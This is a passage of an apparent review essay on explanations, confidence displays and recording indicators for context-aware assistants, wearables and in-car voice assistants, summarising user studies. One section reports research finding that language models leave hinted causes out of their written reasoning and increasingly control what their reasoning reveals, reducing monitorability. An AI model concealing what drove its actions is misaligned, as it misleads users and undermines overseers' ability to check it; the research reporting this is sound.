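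In Lim and Dey's printed example, most of the evidence favors music, and a good part of it comes from a bar for "hidden features", the measurements they judged too technical to show. The chart shows how much these measurements contributed, but a user who wants to know why the phone detected music can't see what they were. A complete explanation would have been harder to read, and this trade-off already existed in 2011 with a method whose arithmetic fits on one line.

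Lim and Dey tested Laksa by walking around a university campus with participants. At each stop, such as a library or a café, they described an incident, for example the phone ringing loudly while the participant was looking for a book. The participant then thought aloud while using Laksa's explanations on a tablet to find out what had happened. People used the explanations differently depending on what they were trying to find out. Some got stuck because they lacked background knowledge or had approached the problem in an unhelpful way.

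The trial used real locations and activities, which made it more lifelike than a test on a screen. But an experimenter walked beside each participant and told them there was something to investigate, so the trial is better evidence of how explanations confuse people than of how often people would open them.

### Showing how sure the system is

Hardly anyone in the 2009 survey asked how certain an application was, but earlier experiments had found that this information can change what people do. The clearest evidence comes from *Evaluating the Effects of Displaying Uncertainty in Context-Aware Applications* (Antifakos, Schwaninger and Schiele, 2004), which simulated an assistant that reminds people what to pack.

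Twenty-four students saw ten numbers between 1 and 20 for between 0.2 and 3.2 seconds, then tried to tick the same numbers on a list. To help them, a program marked each of the ten correct numbers in red with probability *p* and each of the ten wrong ones with probability 1 − *p*, so a marked number was correct with probability *p*. The value of *p* was 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. In some trials, the students also saw a label for the quality of the marking.

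Half the students gained one point for each correct tick and lost two for each wrong one. If such a student does not remember a marked number at all, ticking it earns her on average

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 2 = 3*p* − 2

points. That is a loss of 0.2 points when *p* is 0.6, and a gain of 0.25 or 0.7 points when it is 0.75 or 0.9. A student who knows the quality of the tip can ignore the poor ones and follow the good ones, whereas a student who does not know has to treat them all alike. The other half of the group gained two points and lost only one. For them, following a tip paid off at every level, so the label should have mattered less.

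The results broadly fit this arithmetic. Students ticked more correct numbers when they saw the label, especially when the tip was good and they'd had little time to memorize the numbers. The benefit was larger under the harsher scoring. Overall, the label did not reliably change the number of wrong ticks. Without the label, students seem to have left good tips unused.

Students may have done better with the label partly because they could settle into one strategy. The quality of the tip stayed the same for a block of 30 trials when the label was on, but changed at random from one trial to the next when it was off. A second experiment, in which ten students packed numbered wireless sensors into a cardboard box, also found more correct choices with the label, but it had the same weakness. Several participants said that the display made it easier to understand what the system was doing and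 how well.

A year later, Antifakos, Kern and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Towards Improving Trust in Context-Aware Systems by Displaying System Confidence* by varying the confidence at random throughout. They asked 14 students to imagine a phone that automatically chooses whether to ring, vibrate or stay silent. The students watched five-second videos of everyday situations, such as riding a tram or attending a lecture, and after each one rated whether they would check the phone's choice. In one half of the experiment they could see the phone's confidence, which was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

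Students were less inclined to check when the display showed 0.7 or 0.9 than when it showed no figure. Showing 0.5 had no such benefit, and if anything made them slightly more inclined to check. They checked most in situations such as lectures, where a separate group had rated a mistake as serious.

A simple rule would produce this pattern. If *c* is the phone's confidence, *L* the harm done by a mistake and *k* the effort of checking, then checking is worthwhile when

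(1 − *c*) × *L* > *k*

People can usually judge *L* and *k* for themselves, but they need the display to know *c*. Antifakos and colleagues concluded that displaying confidence increases trust. However, the display raised trust only when confidence was fairly high, which fits better with another idea they discuss, that a display can help people match their trust to what the system deserves. The students were also rating what they would do with an imaginary phone, so they did not risk the embarrassment a real one could cause.

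Rukzio, Hamard and colleagues (2006), however, reported in *Visualization of Uncertainty in Context Aware Mobile Applications* that users of a mobile application took slightly longer and made slightly more errors when it displayed its confidence. Users have to read and interpret a confidence figure, and this can be worth the effort only if they have a decision to make that depends on it, as the students with the red numbers had.

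In 2011, Lim and Dey ran a large controlled study of two applications, one that sensed location and one that recognized sounds. They varied how certain each application was and whether it gave explanations. Explanations helped when certainty was high, but they harmed people's impressions of an application when it behaved appropriately while displaying low certainty.

This doesn't conflict with the experiments on memory and phone settings, because the researchers measured different things. Antifakos and his colleagues measured correct choices and the intention to check, while Lim and Dey found harm to people's opinion of the application. Suppose a phone correctly stays silent in a lecture but shows that it was only 55% sure, and its owner now thinks less of it. If the phone is right in only about 55% of such cases, her lower opinion is justified, because the phone was partly lucky this time,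 and it could help her avoid an embarrassing ring later.

The case is different if the phone is right 95% of the time when it shows 55% confidence. Then the display misleads her, and she may waste effort checking or give up a good product. To tell these situations apart, an experimenter has to know whether the system's confidence is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that the system is right about 70% of the time when it displays 70%. In the experiments on memory and phone settings, the researchers generated the tips and settings from the same probabilities they displayed, so the confidence was calibrated by construction, but a real assistant's confidence may not be.

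The 2011 result also gives manufacturers an incentive to hide an assistant's uncertainty. If the assistant is usually right, users may think less of it when it shows uncertainty than when it doesn't, even when that information would help them decide what to check.

### When the assistant is a language model

The toolkit takes a Why answer from the same tree that made the decision, so the answer includes only conditions that contributed to it. An assistant built on a language model has no such tree. If a wearer asks why it silenced her notifications, the model usually generates a reply as it does any other text, from the conversation so far and what it learned in training, so the reply isn't guaranteed to match what happened.

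Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the output. Faithfulness matters a great deal for the benefit that Lim, Dey and Avrahami measured. Suppose the glasses went quiet because the wearer's calendar showed "study", but the assistant explains that it was because she was in a library. The explanation is plausible and satisfies her, so she now expects the glasses to be quiet in every library. On Saturday, when her calendar is empty, they announce a message while she is in a library. Without an explanation, she would at least have been aware that she didn't know when the glasses go quiet.

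One way to test faithfulness is to plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now well out of date, so these rates should not be applied to current assistants. But the experiment showed that a model can write sensible reasoning that leaves out what changed its answer.

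More recent evidence suggests that better models have not solved the problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studies *monitorability*, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested models before release and found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

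The institute is concerned with overseers who need to catch an agent doing something harmful, so its findings are indirect evidence about a wearer who wonders why her glasses went quiet. But the wearer may get only one spoken sentence composed afterward, whereas overseers can often read the model's working and have time to study it. If the working becomes a less complete record of how the model reached its answer, a summary based on it is unlikely to be more complete. Such a summary could also include unsupported causes, like those that models added to accurate descriptions of students' days in the explanations Zhu and colleagues checked.

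Explanations may not improve users' opinions of an assistant. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users a copy of a Reddit page with an assistant beside a post. The assistant displayed either a summary alone or a summary, topic tags and a fact-check. For half the participants, it also had a panel headed "Why this analysis", which gave a brief reason for its output. The panel did not reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent or affect participants' trust in its ability, its integrity or its concern for their interests.

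This differs from the 2009 result, in which Why explanations increased trust, but the tasks were very different. The earlier participants studied many examples and could use the explanations to work out a rule, whereas the Reddit users saw one brief presentation and had nothing to predict afterward. Mao and colleagues measured impressions, so the panel may have improved people's understanding without raising their opinion of the assistant. The assistant was also on a web page, where users can easily skip a panel, whereas someone wearing an earpiece cannot skim a spoken explanation.

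Wording that expresses doubt has had clearer effects. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers, suggests phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" and draws on an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When the search engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people had less confidence in it and were less inclined to agree with its answers, and their own answers were more accurate. The earlier findings about displayed confidence were similar, in that showing doubt lowered people's opinion of the system and improved their decisions.

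Microsoft warns that such measures against excessive reliance can backfire and should be tested with a product's actual users. One danger is that hedges may appear as often in correct answers as in wrong ones. A phrase like "I'm not sure" then does not help users decide which answers to check, and they may soon stop noticing it.

Some explanations can still be exact, because a language model is only one part of an assistant. If ordinary program code requires approval for any purchase above $50, "I'm asking because this costs $64" is as reliable as an answer from the decision tree. So is a log in which the software records what the microphone picked up, which calendar entries it passed to the model, and what action followed. The log shows what information the model received, but not which parts of it affected the action.

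What If questions offer a way to find that out. An assistant could rerun the model on the same situation with one thing changed, such as an empty calendar, and report whether it would still have silenced the notifications. The answer comes from the model's behavior rather than from its own explanation, which could be wrong. The assistant would need several runs because a model may respond differently to the same input, and each run takes time and computing power.

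In the 2009 experiment, What If explanations did not make people better at predicting the system. But software could try a number of changes for the wearer, find the smallest one that reverses the decision, and report it: "If your calendar had been empty, I would have read the message out." This would be a Why Not answer, a type that did raise accuracy.

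## Experiments on whether people notice a sensing light

People rarely ask for an explanation until something has made them curious. If a camera starts recording unexpectedly, the only clue may be a small light beside the lens, which the user has to notice while busy with something else. Researchers have tested how often people notice such lights, mostly on laptops and phones, and found low rates.

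### A webcam that starts recording unannounced

For *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues told 98 people in a laboratory that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Each sat at a laptop with a blue light next to its webcam and spent 10 to 15 minutes reading a passage, writing an essay, playing a number game or watching a talk. At a random moment after the first five minutes, the light came on and the webcam recorded for ten seconds. Participants then took a short test on paper in front of the same laptop, and the webcam recorded for another ten seconds.

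Participants then answered a questionnaire about whether anything unexpected had happened. Twenty-seven people (27.6%) mentioned the light or the webcam for the computer task, and nobody did for the paper task. On the next page, participants chose which events had occurred from a list of six possibilities, including a light turning on, the screen flickering and the computer restarting. Forty-four people (44.9%) picked the light for the computer task, and five (5.1%) picked it for the paper task.

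The open question probably misses some people who saw the light but didn't think it worth mentioning. The list could lead others to pick the light even though they hadn't noticed it. But the light got only five picks from the same list for the paper task, so few people can have been choosing it at random.

Ninety-four participants let the researchers use the webcam's recordings, which provided a check that didn't depend on memory. Three researchers independently judged whether each person had looked at the camera. They concluded that 46 people (48.9%) had looked during the computer task and four (4.3%) during the paper task, which is close to the figures from the list. The similarity is reassuring, but because only totals were compared, it doesn't show that the people who looked were the ones who picked the light. The recordings also can't show how often people glance at a webcam when its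 light is off, because the webcam recorded only when the light was on.

All 46 looked within the first four seconds, 33 of them immediately. Anyone who missed the light coming on apparently didn't find it in the remaining six seconds.

The computer task people were doing made no reliable difference to whether they noticed the light. Unprompted, 46% of the readers mentioned it, compared with 9% of those watching the talk, but each group had fewer than 30 people, and most of the gap disappeared when they saw the list. Whether people were looking at the screen at all made a much larger difference, even though those doing the paper test were also sitting in front of the laptop, with the light not far above the page.

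### From seeing the light to knowing what it means

The list had separate entries for "a light above the screen turned on" and "the webcam began recording", so it is possible to estimate how many people understood the light. Of the 44 who picked the light for the computer task, 20 did not also pick the recording. That leaves 24 of the 98 participants, or about a quarter, who reported both:

(44 / 98) × (24 / 44) = 0.449 × 0.545 ≈ 0.245

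The first factor is the share of people who noticed the light, and the second is the share of those people who understood it. The two shares are similarly low. The result would have risen only to 54.5% if everyone had noticed the light but understood it no better, and to 44.9% if everyone who noticed it had understood it.

The second factor may be too low. Portnoff and colleagues point out that some people may not have realized they could pick several entries, although the instructions allowed it. Nine others picked the recording but not the light, perhaps because they thought one implied the other. Even counting them, only 33.7% of the people whom the webcam recorded during the computer task reported the recording. In the paper test, three people reported both the light and the recording.

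People who understand the light may still not suspect a problem when it comes on. Before the experiment, the same researchers surveyed 492 webcam owners online, and 19 said that their webcam light had once come on when they weren't using the camera. Eighteen attributed this to normal behavior or human error. The other had ransomware that had switched on the webcam to frighten its victim. Many of the 18 may have been right, but they couldn't tell from the light, which looks the same whoever started the recording.

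### A sign that fills the screen

Portnoff and colleagues then tried a much larger sign. Whenever the webcam turned on, a translucent red camera filled the middle of the screen and blinked three times in three seconds. It then shrank into the upper right corner and blinked there for another seven seconds. They randomly assigned 81 new people, 44 to see the red camera along with the usual light and 37 to see the light alone. Everyone watched the talk and then took the paper test.

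| What participants reported | Light only (37 people) | Light and red camera (44 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer task: mentioned the sign unprompted | 16.2% | 65.9% |
| Computer task: picked the sign from the list | 40.5% | 93.2% |
| Computer task: picked "the webcam began recording" | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| Paper task: mentioned the sign unprompted | 2.7% | 40.9% |
| Paper task: picked the sign from the list | 5.4% | 59.1% |
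| Paper task: picked "the webcam began recording" | 5.4% | 18.2% |

Far more people noticed the red camera, even when they were working on paper. But during the computer task, people were no more likely to report that the webcam was recording. The share who did fell from 37.8% to 25.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. Of the 41 people who picked the red camera from the list, at most 11 also picked the recording. Several remembered only red arrows or flashing symbols.

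This result is strange because the list described the sign as "a red camera image". Some people may have thought that by picking this entry they had already reported the recording. Others may have taken the sign for part of the experiment or a fault in the video. More people noticed the sign without any clear gain in understanding, so a designer who makes a sign more noticeable can't assume that the same share of those who notice it will understand it.

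The 59% figure for the paper task may also be too high. The paper test always came second, so people who had seen the red camera sign flash across the screen a few minutes earlier could have been watching for it again. Since the new sign was larger, redder and more animated than the light, we can't tell which of these changes mattered. In a pilot, making the ordinary light blink brought no significant improvement, but the hardware could blink it only once every two seconds.

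### What a larger sign would cost

The 44 people in the red-camera group each saw the sign only twice. Someone with it on her own computer would see it every time she joined a video call or scanned a document. If she used the camera 20 times a day, and a program turned it on without her permission once a year, she would see the sign about 7,300 times a year, and only one of those times would indicate unauthorized use. She would also spend a minute a day looking through a blinking red camera.

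The numbers are invented, but the problem is familiar from security warnings. *Habituation* is the tendency to respond less to a signal after meeting it many times. Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *I'm trying not to get hacked*, note that some earlier studies cite it as a reason people dismiss so many security notifications. Habituation would particularly weaken a large sign, because the sign's advantage is that it attracts attention.

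In *Are my Apps Peeking?* (2020), Hassib, Abdelmoteleb and Khamis had 15 people read articles on a phone that repeatedly signaled that its front camera was in use. The signal was a notification, a colored frame around the screen or a small window showing the camera's picture. Participants rated the frame least annoying but hardest to understand. They rated the camera window most annoying and were most inclined to turn it off. The notification was easiest to understand, but one participant said he might ignore it because so many other apps send notifications.

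Only the ratings for ease of understanding differed reliably. With 15 participants, the other differences are suggestive at best. The participants also knew what the signs were for. The pattern is still plausible, though awkward for designers. The frame interrupted people least because it had no words or pictures, which is probably also why they found it hard to interpret.

Hassib and colleagues also distinguished between using the camera and processing its images, which a recording indicator usually doesn't do. Their frame was orange when an app was using the camera and red when it was processing the images, for instance to analyze a face. Participants wanted to know about both. In Bellotti and Sellen's terms, the red frame is a cue about construction, though it doesn't show the result of the processing.

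Hassib and colleagues recommend using a prominent sign in sensitive situations and a modest one the rest of the time, which would reduce distraction. They also suggest an end-of-day report on which apps used the camera. Users would see the report too late to stop a recording, but it wouldn't interrupt them while they were doing something else.

### Colored dots on phones

Phones now use a much smaller sign. Since iOS 14, iPhones have shown a green dot at the top of the screen when an app is using the camera and an orange dot when it is using the microphone (Gadget Hacks, *Here's Why You're Always Seeing Green & Orange Dots on Your iPhone*). When an app uses both, the orange dot may appear only for a moment, so the microphone may be on even when only the green dot is showing. Google added a similar indicator to Android 12 in late 2021.

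Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators*, tested the Android dot with 122 people and analyzed the answers of 120. They first taught everyone what the dot means, along with some other new features to hide the study's purpose. Participants then did four tasks on their own phones in realistic copies of popular apps. In two tasks, the app had an obvious reason to use a sensor, such as taking a picture to send to a friend. In the other two, it had none. The simulated camera came on while people posted a tweet, or the microphone came on while they chose a song, and the dot was the only clue. For each participant, the dot appeared in one task of each kind.

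When the dot was the only clue, six of the 120 people (5%) correctly reported that the app had used the camera or microphone and when it did so. Four reported the camera and two the microphone.

After every task, the researchers asked whether the app had used the camera or microphone. Participants had answered this question three times before the song task, which came last, so they had good reason to expect it again. Even so, only two of the 57 people who had the dot in that task noticed it.

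Afterward, participants looked through screenshots of what they had done, including one that showed the dot. Of the 114 who had missed the dot the first time, ten picked out the right screenshot. Distraction can't fully explain why people miss the dot, because these participants were looking at still images with nothing else to do. The dot may be too small, or people may not connect it with a sensor even after a lesson on what it means.

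Portnoff's participants only had to report a light, while Guerra's had to report that a sensor was in use, so the 5% for the phone dot is not directly comparable with Portnoff's 45%. A fairer comparison is with the 24.5% to 33.7% who reported that the webcam was recording, which is still much higher than 5%.

In tasks where the app had a reason to use a sensor, the dot made little difference. People identified the use 83.3% of the time with the dot and 77.5% without it, a difference that could be chance. Most knew the camera was on because they could see its picture on the screen. During a voice call, where the only other sign was a microphone icon, 74.6% recognized that the app was using the microphone with the dot and 61.4% without it.

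Guerra and colleagues also tested a larger indicator with 38 people. For five seconds, a pop-up showed a red icon of the sensor and named the app using it, while red bands widened and narrowed at the sides of the screen. When there was no other clue, people noticed the sensor was in use in 27 of 38 cases with the pop-up and in 4 of 38 with the ordinary dot.

In this experiment, understanding improved along with noticing, unlike in the experiment with the red camera. The obvious difference is that the pop-up included words, and participants had also learned about it in advance. The researchers did not ask how annoying the pop-up was. Some of the 38 participants had taken part in the earlier experiment, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

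These results are also weak evidence against habituation. Thirty-three of the 120 people in the main experiment regularly used Android 12 or later, so they had already been exposed to the dot. Four of them noticed it, compared with two of the other 87. If months of exposure had made people stop noticing the dot, the regular users should have done worse. But only six people noticed it in total, the dot had been around for about a year at most, and people who update their phones early may pay more attention to indicators like this. Measuring habituation would require following the same people over weeks, which neither Guerra's team nor Portnoff's did.

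More recently, Johnson and colleagues watched seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities use a weather app while the phone recorded its screen and sound, then pointed out the indicators on paper to learn how they interpreted them. Four interpreted the microphone dot from the Wi-Fi or battery icon beside it. One guessed it had to do with charging, because orange means a low battery on his own devices. Five interpreted the screen-recording sign from the clock it overlapped.

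Seven participants are too few to estimate how often people infer a colored dot's meaning from whatever is next to it, and most of the seven had Down syndrome. Their reasoning was sensible, though, because a plain colored dot has no meaning of its own, and there is no obvious reason why other phone users wouldn't reason the same way.

### Lights on smart speakers

Smart speakers are closer than phones to the assistants discussed so far, because they listen for a wake word all day and many have no screen. In *Investigating Users' Perceptions of Light Behaviors in Smart-Speakers*, Kunchay, Wang and Abdullah (2019) showed 243 owners short animations of the lights on their own brand of speaker and asked what each one meant. Amazon's Echo devices had 12 light patterns and Google's Home devices had 17. On average, owners identified 34% of the patterns.

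The study tested only whether people understood the light patterns, since it showed them the animations directly. In daily life they also have to notice the light, and only 25% said they always or almost always pay attention when it signals something. 82.7% recognized the best-known pattern, which shows that a Google device is being reset to its factory settings. The patterns for a muted microphone were not among the ten best known, and fewer than half of the owners recognized the tenth. Many people may therefore be unable to tell from the light whether their speaker can hear them.

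Owners who used their speakers more often were no better at identifying the lights, which suggests that people may not learn what a light means through use. A speaker usually answers aloud, so its owner can use it for years without learning what the lights mean.

Amazon has since reduced the burden a little. *Light Indicators for Alexa+ on Echo Dot Max and Echo Studio*, a help page for its 2025 models, says that owners can ask Alexa about any light they see. This could help people understand a light, but only after they have noticed it and wondered about it. Amazon's *AVS UX Attention System* requires other manufacturers that build Alexa into their products to use lights that are visible at a glance in the expected lighting. The blue light on Portnoff's laptops would probably have met that requirement, but more than half of the people in front of it apparently didn't glance at it.

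### What carries over to wearables

None of these experiments involved glasses or pendants, which differ from the devices tested in ways that mostly make an indicator harder to notice. The most basic difference is that a wearer often can't see a light on the front of her own glasses, so she depends on a second light, like the inward-facing one on Google's glasses. The front light faces the people around her, but it may still be too subtle for them to notice, according to earlier research reported in *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025).

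It is hard to predict from the laptop results how well a wearer would notice a sensing light on a head-worn device. The light moves with her head, so she can't turn away from it as people did when they took the paper test. But it sits at the edge of her vision, and she may be in bright sun or talking to someone. The result is easier to predict for a device in her pocket or clipped to her jacket, because its light is farther from her line of sight than the webcam's light was from the paper, and only about 5% of people noticed the webcam's light during the paper test.

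She also has fewer other clues. Most of Guerra's participants knew that the camera was on because they saw its picture. Glasses without a display can't show that picture, nor the red camera or pop-up that worked best as signs. Glasses with a display could, but a warning that fills the view is a hazard to someone crossing a road. Sound is the obvious alternative, but only 18% of the participants in *Aware* (2016) noticed a camera's shutter sound while they were browsing the web.

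The people who looked at the webcam did so when its light came on. This adds to the doubt about relying on a start signal for glasses that sense all day. A light that changed whenever the system started storing something would give the wearer more changes to notice, but she would have to learn two meanings instead of one.

*Aware* describes software that instead automatically blocks any use of the camera or microphone that doesn't follow from something the user did. That makes good sense for a phone, but it wouldn't suit a proactive assistant, one that offers help without being asked, because such an assistant works by sensing without a command.

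All of the detection rates also depend on the light coming on whenever the sensor does, which is more reliable on some devices than others. Portnoff and colleagues cite a demonstration of defeating the indicator on older Mac laptops, and Do, Park and colleagues, in *Smart Webcam Cover* (2021), cite evidence that malware and law enforcement agencies can record through a webcam while its light stays off.

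Using the laptop figures, the chance that a user learns of an unauthorized recording from the light is roughly *r* × 0.245, where *r* is the probability that the light comes on during such a recording. In ordinary use *r* may be 1, but an attacker who can keep the light off will do so. The light is also off for most of the day, and people mainly take that as reassurance that nobody is watching. That reassurance is justified only to the extent that the light reliably comes on during recording.

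A physical cover doesn't have this weakness, and nobody has to notice the moment it changes, but people forget to close it. Of 200 webcam-cover users whom Do and colleagues surveyed, 61.5% could recall a recent time when they had left the camera uncovered and wished they hadn't. The team therefore designed a cover that closes by itself when the webcam's light goes off and opens only when the user presses a button. An attacker who controlled the light could keep the cover from closing but couldn't open it.

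Physical controls seem to suit microphones as well. In an online experiment with 261 people, Ahmad, Akter and colleagues (2022) found that participants considered voice assistants with built-in physical controls more trustworthy and easier to use than those without. The experiment measured opinions of the designs, not whether people would use the controls. With glasses meant to help all day, the wearer would also lose that help whenever she closed the shutter.

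## Experiments comparing sound, vibration and visual feedback

People often miss a small light, so a designer might use a sound or a vibration instead. Either can reach someone who is looking elsewhere, but each has its own weaknesses. Recent experiments with mock-up cars, watches, glasses and headsets offer some guidance about when to use each. They offer very little evidence about whether such cues make people feel more in control, because most of the researchers changed several things at once or measured something else.

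### What each channel can carry

Suppose the glasses in the café have just put lunch in the wearer's calendar. A spoken message, "Adding lunch on Thursday at noon", would take about two and a half seconds at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute. A buzz on her wrist could take half a second, but she would learn from it only that something had happened. *Gesture and Audio-Haptic Guidance Techniques to Direct Conversations with Intelligent Voice Interfaces* (Rajaram, Surale et al., 2025) describes this as a trade-off between how much a channel can express and how long people take to process it.

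Wearers also find it hard to tell many vibration patterns apart. In their prototype, Rajaram and colleagues used distinct signals only for the microphone turning on and turning off, and confirmed all other gestures with the same signal. In their pilot tests, people needed a sound along with the vibration to understand what the system was doing.

A visual sign can last longer than a sound, but looking at it may be dangerous. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on this problem in cars. It notes that even a hands-free conversation shrinks the area in which a driver notices things, so a spoken message leaves her eyes free but still takes some of her attention.

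Vibration is the most discreet of the three channels and the least useful for accountability, because only the wearer feels it. A loudspeaker or an outward-facing light could also inform people nearby.

| | Sound | Vibration | Visual sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can carry | Speech: almost anything, slowly. A tone: a few learned meanings | A few learned patterns, or simply "something changed" | A light: a few colors or movements. A display: text and pictures |
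| How long it lasts | Until the sound ends | Until the vibration ends, unless it repeats | As long as it stays on |
| How people miss it | Noise, music, other speech, hearing loss | Movement, a loose strap, confusion with another device's buzz | Looking elsewhere, bright sun, poor eyesight |
| Whom it reaches | The wearer through an earpiece, or everyone nearby through a loudspeaker | The wearer only | Whoever can see it and happens to look |
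| What it interrupts | Conversation and listening | Concentration, sometimes including listening | Watching the road, a task or another person |

Fang, Zulfikar and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Goldilocks Time Window for Proactive Interventions in Wearable AI Systems* that the best moment to interrupt depends partly on which channel the system uses, because some channels are more intrusive than others. In one of their prototypes, the instructions to the AI model suggest speaking when the user has been quiet for a while and nobody else is talking. That timing suits advice, but a cue that recording has started has to come when the recording starts, even if someone is in the middle of a sentence.

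State cues such as "listening" and "searching" report what the system is doing, whereas content is an answer, a suggestion or a target to respond to. The two can place quite different demands on the same channel, so a result about one need not hold for the other. Vibration, for example, might work well for reporting that a microphone is on but poorly for offering a suggestion, or the other way around.

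### How researchers measure the sense of control

The simplest method is to ask people, after they have used a system, to rate statements such as "I felt in control of the interaction with the system". Ratings are easy to collect and work with any kind of assistant, but they may partly reflect how much people liked the assistant.

*Intentional binding* is an indirect measure that uses people's sense of time. In a typical experiment, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates how much time passed in between. People usually give a shorter estimate when they pressed the key themselves than when a machine moved their finger. The difference is

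binding = *J*<sub>passive</sub> − *J*<sub>active</sub>

where *J* is the average estimate in each case. Suppose the real gap is 250 milliseconds, and participants estimate 240 when a machine moves their finger and 180 when they press the key themselves. Binding is then 60 milliseconds. (These numbers are invented.) Researchers treat a larger difference as a sign of a stronger sense of control. Nobody mentions control to the participants, so they can't easily slant their answers.

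Behavioral measures of people's sense of control can disagree with their own ratings. Evangelou and colleagues had people press a virtual button that produced a tone, and varied the mid-air touch sensation that went with it. The sensation was dynamic, fixed, present only when the press was complete, or absent. When the touch did not fit what participants saw, their sense of control weakened on the behavioral measure but not in their ratings.

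One possible reason is that the measures pick up different stages of the same process. According to *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration*, a review, people feel in control when they compare what happened with what they intended and find a match. A slight mismatch between touch and sight might disturb this comparison without the person noticing, so she has nothing to report. But when she rates her control, she can also draw on what she knows. If she knows that the button works only when she presses it, she may well say she was in control, whatever she felt at the time.

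Another possibility is that binding measures people's belief that one event caused the other, which may make the two seem closer together whether or not people feel in control.

Evangelou and colleagues isolated the effect of a cue on the sense of control by changing only the touch sensation. But the cue confirmed something the user had just done and already knew about, whereas a context-aware assistant's state cues often have to report something the user didn't do.

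Binding is hard to use with such an assistant because the user must act and the result must follow quickly, usually within about a second. The wearer in the café did nothing to create the calendar entry except say "Sure" to a friend, and an agent that plans a car trip may take half a minute. Researchers who study assistants therefore mostly use ratings, often of something related, such as trust or workload.

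Testing how a state cue affects users' sense of control requires changing only the cue and then measuring that sense of control. The closest recent experiments on assistants and wearables have done one of these but not both.

### An in-car assistant that reports its progress

Kirmayr and colleagues tested whether an in-car assistant built on a language model should keep the driver informed during tasks that take it a while. For example, a driver might ask the car to take her to Mr. Bergheim, find his address in an email and add a charging stop if the battery will drop below 10%.

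Forty-five people recruited from a car company sat in a full-size car mock-up with a loudspeaker and a tablet. They did half of the tasks with the car parked and nothing else to do, and the other half while keeping a simulated car in its lane by clicking a mouse.

One version of the assistant clicked and displayed "I am planning" when it received the request, then stayed silent until it had finished. The other gave an update about every five seconds, in speech and on the tablet. For example, it said it had found Mr. Bergheim in the contacts, and later that it was checking the battery. Both versions finished speaking after 26 seconds for a three-step task and 45 seconds for a six-step task.

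| Rating | Scale | Effect of the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed | 1 to 7 | About 1.2 points faster |
| Trust | 1 to 7 | About 0.3 points higher |
| Workload | 0 to 100 | About 4.4 points lower |
| Dependability, which covers perceived control and predictability | −3 to +3 | About 0.4 points higher |

The effect on perceived speed was by far the largest. Participants rated the 45-second task with updates as faster than the 26-second task without them (4.97 against 4.10). The effect on trust was much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.60 points.

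Workload fell slightly with the updates, mainly because participants were less frustrated. Ratings of mental demand and time pressure did not differ reliably. Kirmayr and colleagues had expected the updates to increase workload, since participants had to listen to more separate messages. In interviews, some participants said that small pieces of information were easier to take in than one long report at the end.

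These benefits did not depend much on whether participants were also driving. The advantage in perceived speed was largest for long tasks in the parked car, presumably because people had nothing to do but wait. But the simulated driving may have been too easy to reveal whether updates distract a driver, since the increase in workload while driving could have been due to chance. All the outcomes were also ratings, so none measured how well people stayed in their lane.

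The updates combined state cues with parts of the answer. "Searching for a McDonald's" is a state cue, while the news that there is one five minutes off the route is part of the answer. The silent version also had state cues, the click and the on-screen message. Kirmayr and colleagues were therefore comparing information given in pieces with information given all at once, not the presence of a state cue with its absence. Speech and text always came together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

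They conclude that updates with content seem to work better than bare signs of progress, such as "working on it". That may be right, but they didn't test bare signs in the experiment, so the conclusion depends mostly on earlier research. This gap is important for designers of glasses without a display, because a soft tick every few seconds would be far less intrusive than a running commentary, and many wearers would probably prefer it if it made the wait seem nearly as short.

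Updates might also give drivers more actual control. A driver who hears that the assistant has taken the address from the wrong email can stop it before it starts navigating. Participants had no such mistakes to catch because the researchers had written the replies in advance, so their higher dependability ratings could reflect feeling informed rather than using the information.

In the interviews, participants wanted the assistant to check with them before it contacted people or handled email, but to choose a fast-food stop without asking. This resembles the rule Bellotti and Edwards proposed, except that participants cared about how serious a mistake would be as well as how uncertain the assistant was. Many also wanted a mute button, and some expected to need fewer updates once the assistant had proved reliable. They were predicting their own behavior after about an hour with a scripted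 assistant, so the details may not be reliable.

### Colors and movement on a car's screen

*Visual Feedback for In-Car Voice Assistants* (Marinissen and Bazilinskyy, 2026) came closer to isolating a state cue. Twenty-four people in Belgium gave voice commands to an assistant while watching driving footage from a video game and searching it for answers to written questions. The assistant's screen was off to the right, as in a car.

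The assistant could speak in every version, and only its visual feedback changed: none, a conventional pulsing dot, or a display of changing colors that people could see out of the corner of their eye. Both visual versions had separate signs for listening, success and failure. Once in each version, the experimenter secretly left speech recognition off, so that the assistant seemed to ignore a command.

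Eighteen participants liked the color display best, four preferred the dot, and one preferred no visual feedback. The color display also had the highest average rating for helping participants understand what the system was doing. That rating was reliably higher only than the rating for the version with no visual feedback, which is a weak comparison because that version gave participants no visual feedback to rate. The color display did not reliably improve the overall grade, satisfaction or usefulness compared with the dot, but participants felt less need for sound with it.

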